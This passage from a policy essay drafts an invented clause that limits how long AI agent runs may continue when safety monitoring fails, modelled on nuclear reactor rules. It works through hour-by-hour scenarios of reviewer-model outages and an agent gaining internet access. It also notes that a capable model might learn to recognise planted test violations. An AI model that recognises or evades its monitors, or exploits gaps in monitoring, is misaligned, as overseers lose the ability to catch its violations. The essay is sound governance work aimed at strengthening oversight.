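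The 30 minutes come from OpenAI's rule on security alarms. The reactor default allows an hour, but pausing a training run takes much less preparation than shutting down a reactor.

The next provision is the equivalent of the restriction on changing modes:

> While any Condition or the default applies, the developer must not start a run, add agents, give agents new tools or resume a paused run.

Unlike the reactor rule, the clause has no exception based on a risk assessment, because a developer without a tested risk model could not support one.

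The fallback state is called Paused:

> In the Paused state, no agent produces output or uses a tool. The developer keeps the saved run and its logs, and protects the model's weights as before.

To leave this state, the developer must pass both tests, record the cause of the failure, and finish reviewing the logs from the period without full safeguards. The stop must also work when the run is misbehaving. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, OpenAI built its stop into the infrastructure that serves the model, so the stop does not depend on each research job shutting itself down. In the invented clause, the developer tests the stop weekly, and isolation counts as down if the stop fails.

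### Extending the time

An outside body with the power to refuse has to exist before anyone can extend the four hours, so the rule begins with a condition:

> No extension is available until an outside body has agreed in writing to decide requests at any hour and has staff on site who can check the safeguards.

OpenAI has already brought in some candidates for deciding whether a run may continue. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would independently evaluate the company's alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The protocols cover on-site work, dispute resolution and publication. Making decisions about runs would be an additional role, and the assessors would need staff on call for it.

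Once such a body exists, these terms would apply:

| Point | Draft rule | Practice for Notices of Enforcement Discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | The outside body and the developer's head of safety must both agree | The NRC's regional office decides and needs headquarters' agreement to grant |
| Excluded grounds | Planned work, cost, release dates, competitors' conduct, any loss of isolation, a limit that has already passed | Planned maintenance, past violations, refused amendments, operation beyond a safety limit |
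| Maximum | 12 hours or 100 agent-days in total, with one extension per fault | No absolute limit; special justification for longer requests |
| Compensatory measures | Halve the number of agents, withdraw tools that reach shared systems, have a person read samples of the logs | Measures that lower the risk during the notice |
| Written reasons | Developer applies in writing before the time ends; outside body gives reasons within one working day | Written request and reply follow the call, each within two working days |
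| Publication | Both documents within five working days, without details that would help an attacker | NRC publishes the request and its letter |
| Expiry | Runs pause within 5 minutes, with no renewal | Licensee must comply again; extension only while an amendment is under review |

If the time runs out before the outside body decides, the runs pause, in line with the NRC's practice. The outside body may also end an extension early, and its agreement to an extension does not excuse whatever caused the fault.

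### A monitoring failure, hour by hour

On Tuesday 12 January 2027, the invented developer has 240 agents working in six environments, so it uses 10 agent-days every hour. At 09:20 a software update stops the reviewer models, but the logs and the other monitoring layers still work.

| Time | Event | What the clause requires |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Monitoring passes its hourly test | Nothing |
| 09:20 | Reviewer models stop; nobody notices | Nothing yet |
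| 10:15 | The 10:00 planted violation has brought no alert; shift lead declares Condition A | No new runs; isolation test by 10:45; logs screened by 11:15; repair by 13:00 |
| 10:40 | Isolation passes in all six environments | Repeat every hour |
| 11:05 | An older reviewer model has screened the logs since 09:00 | Repeat every hour |
| 12:10 | Engineers expect to finish the repair at 16:00 | Prepare to pause, or request an extension |
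| 13:00 | Time expires, after 40 agent-days | Pause the runs by 13:05 |

The deadline is 13:00 because the four hours count from 09:00, when monitoring last passed its test. If the repair finishes at 16:00 and the log review takes until 19:00, the pause lasts about six hours. The developer can then continue from its saved copies.

Now suppose an outside body exists and at 12:50 grants an extension to 17:00. The developer halves the number of agents at 13:00. At 14:10 a server restart activates a network setting from the same update, which gives one environment a route to the internet. The hourly isolation test finds the route at 14:40. This is equivalent to two failed trains at a plant, so Condition C applies and every run must pause by 14:45.

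By then the runs have used about 49 agent-days. For up to 35 minutes, 20 agents had internet access while part of the monitoring was down, and the developer must find out whether any of them used it. Without the extension, the internet route would have opened while no agents were running. A careful assessor would have asked at 12:50 what else the update had changed, as the NRC asks whether a fault could affect other equipment.

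OpenAI's September 2026 incident would have fallen under Condition B. A person began reviewing the alert within 18 minutes. If the review had confirmed the breach at once and the pause had taken up to five more minutes, the model would have had access for at most 23 minutes. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI now stops the work automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, which should be faster.

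After the September incident, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, IT之家 reports. The clause sets no minimum length for a pause, so it might have allowed an earlier restart. A developer would still need to decide for itself whether to require more than passing the tests after an incident.

### Late discovery

A reactor crew that finds a fault late still gets the full repair time. Here the time spent without noticing the fault comes out of the repair time:

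> The time for restoring monitoring counts from the start of the last test that it passed.

On 12 January this left the developer 2 hours and 45 minutes for repairs after it declared the fault. Testing every ten minutes would have left more time, so the rule gives developers a reason to test often.

Another provision addresses clocks that stop too early, as at Comanche Peak:

> Monitoring counts as restored only when it has passed its test and the developer has recorded a cause that explains the failure. If the same symptom returns within 14 days, the original time limit continues to run as if it had never stopped.

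Under this rule, the chiller's second failure nine days after the first would have led straight to a shutdown.

The exception's wording cannot help if the test misses the fault. A monitor that catches the planted violation every hour may still miss other kinds, and a capable model might learn to recognise the planted ones. Outside assessors could insert their own without warning, which would make the test harder to anticipate, but they can't plant a kind of violation that nobody has thought of. Staff could also dismiss a failed test as a problem with the test, so the record should include every failure and the reason for disregarding any of them.

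### Planned outages

At OpenAI's estimated 20% overhead for monitoring, a developer that switched it off for four hours every day would free computing power equal to about 3% of the monitored work. The clause rules this out:

> The time allowed in Condition A applies only to faults. Before deliberately taking any part of monitoring out of service, the developer must pause the runs that part covers.

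This is stricter than the reactor rule on planned overhauls. Doing an overhaul before a reactor shuts down can reduce risk during the shutdown, but a paused training run has no such risk to reduce.

Some evaluations require a weaker safeguard, as OpenAI's cybersecurity test in July 2026 did. The NRC's template handles special tests through separate LCOs, which change specified requirements for the test and have their own actions. A developer could write a similar provision for evaluations that deliberately weaken a safeguard. It might require the developer to have tested every other safeguard within the previous hour.

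A team can still get around the ban through neglect. If the reviewer models crash after every update and nobody fixes the cause, each crash counts as a new fault even though everyone expects it. An assessor could look for faults that cluster around updates or shortages of computing power.

### Repeated extensions

Each extension may be reasonable while the total keeps growing. The clause therefore limits the sum:

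> In any 30 days, the developer may use no more than 150 agent-days in Condition A, whatever the cause. Once it reaches that total, Condition A allows no further repair time.

After 12 January, the hypothetical developer would have about 101 agent-days left to use until mid-February. Calling the next failure a new fault would not give it more, because the total does not depend on the cause.

The second completion time in older reactor specifications was a similar cap, and the Technical Specification Task Force's *Eliminate Second Completion Times* proposed removing it to prevent unnecessary actions. The cap can force a shutdown when two unrelated faults overlap. That is a serious disruption at a reactor, but an AI developer would face a pause of a few hours.

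The limit also depends on how the developer counts agents. If one agent can start ten helpers, the group should count as eleven agents. Even then, an agent does more in a day on faster hardware, so a developer that speeds up its agents increases its exposure without changing the count.

### A competitor's release

Suppose a rival releases a strong new model at noon on 12 January, while the invented developer's monitoring is partly down. The developer may want to continue its run so it can respond, but competitors' conduct, release dates and cost are excluded as grounds for an exception.

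Developers have written the opposite rule into their frameworks before. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* describes a footnote in version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy, under which the company might lower its required safeguards if another laboratory passed or approached a capability threshold without adequate safeguards. The paper calls the provision worrisome, though understandable given competitive incentives.

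Those incentives could justify changing a requirement for months, but they don't explain why a developer needs eight more hours to repair a monitor. A developer that believes it has to lower its standards should change the framework openly. The clause makes this slower:

> A change that loosens this clause takes effect 30 days after the developer publishes it, and never while a Condition applies.

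The wording cannot stop a developer from waiting 30 days and then removing the clause. Only a law or a contract that the developer cannot change alone could prevent that. The wording also cannot stop the developer from describing a commercially urgent request as a difficult repair. Preventing that depends on assessors who can inspect the repair for themselves.

### Comparison with open-ended interim measures

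A framework could instead let the developer rely on interim measures that give comparable protection until it restores the safeguard. On 12 January, the developer could then treat the hourly log screening as comparable and carry on. If the repair were delayed until Friday morning, all 240 agents would work for three days without full monitoring, or 720 agent-days. At the assumed rate, the expected number of violations that full monitoring would have caught is 0.36, compared with 0.02 for the four hours that the clause allows.

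| | Open-ended permission | Timed clause |
|---|---|---|
| If the repair slips | Runs continue | Runs pause at 13:05, or by 21:00 at the latest with an extension |
| Burden of proof | A critic must show that the measures fall short | The developer must show that it restored the safeguard or obtained an extension |
| Evidence for an outsider | The developer's judgement that protection is comparable | Test records and elapsed time |
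| Unexpected need for a long repair | Developer can adapt | Developer must pause |

The last row shows an advantage of the open-ended version. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that highly specific commitments may not suit more capable future systems, because developers understand those systems poorly and safeguards are changing quickly. It suggests that safety cases could make frameworks more flexible.

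A developer can have much of this flexibility and keep the time limit. It could define its monitoring layers and how it tests them in its safety case, and update them as methods improve. The framework would fix only the time allowed, the fallback state and the person who decides. If a new interim measure is as good as the old safeguard, the developer can test it, add it to the safety case, and meet the requirement again.

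### The risk that exceptions become routine

The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, wants governments to set hard requirements for training and deploying AI systems, and an immediate pause for every system that does not meet the institute's proposed standards. This position leaves no room for a timed exception. One argument for such a rule is that staff who have a written exception learn to treat the first few hours without a safeguard as having no consequences.

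The reactor record gives this argument some support, because licensees use repair times for planned overhauls and the NRC granted about 70 notices a year in the early 1990s.

On the other hand, the NRC could see that number and eventually bring it down, because each notice left a record. An AI developer without an exception clause can also run without a safeguard, as OpenAI did with the unmonitored model in July. The invented clause would make such periods countable if the developer published every entry into a Condition each quarter. It could also tighten automatically:

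> If the developer enters Condition A more than six times in 90 days, the 4-hour limit drops to 1 hour for the next 90 days.

This might discourage staff from declaring a seventh fault, so the assessors would have to compare the declarations with the test records.

The objection is strongest for safeguards that seldom fail, because a rule without exceptions would hardly burden the developer. The developer should adopt such a rule wherever it can, as the clause does for isolation. For monitoring, the better choice depends on how often small faults occur, which the developer could measure for a few months before deciding.

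### The basis for the numbers

Another objection is that four hours and 50 agent-days are arbitrary. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) contrasts the NRC, which expects large core meltdowns less than once in 10,000 years, with AI risk frameworks that assign no specific tolerances. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) finds that many companies' frameworks do not explicitly link capabilities to their potential real-world impact.

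The allowed outage times that engineers set by judgement are only a partial answer, because those engineers could rely on a second train. A precise limit such as four hours may also give the false impression that someone has shown it to be safe. The framework should state that its figures are judgements and give the reasons for them.

If an exception has a numerical cap, even a rough violation rate can show that the cap is too high. A developer that used its full 150 agent-days every 30 days would accumulate 1,825 in a year. At one serious violation per 2,000 agent-days, it should expect to miss about 0.9 a year, which is probably too many. Cutting the cap to 15 agent-days would reduce this to about 0.09.

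The rate will also change as models improve. If the next model committed serious violations ten times as often, the same 50 agent-days would include 0.25 of them. The times therefore need an end date too:

> The times in this clause expire when the developer begins training a new model or after six months, whichever comes first. Until the developer publishes new times, Condition A allows no repair time.

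If the developer forgets to update its figures, or cannot agree on new ones, it has to pause its runs whenever the monitoring fails.
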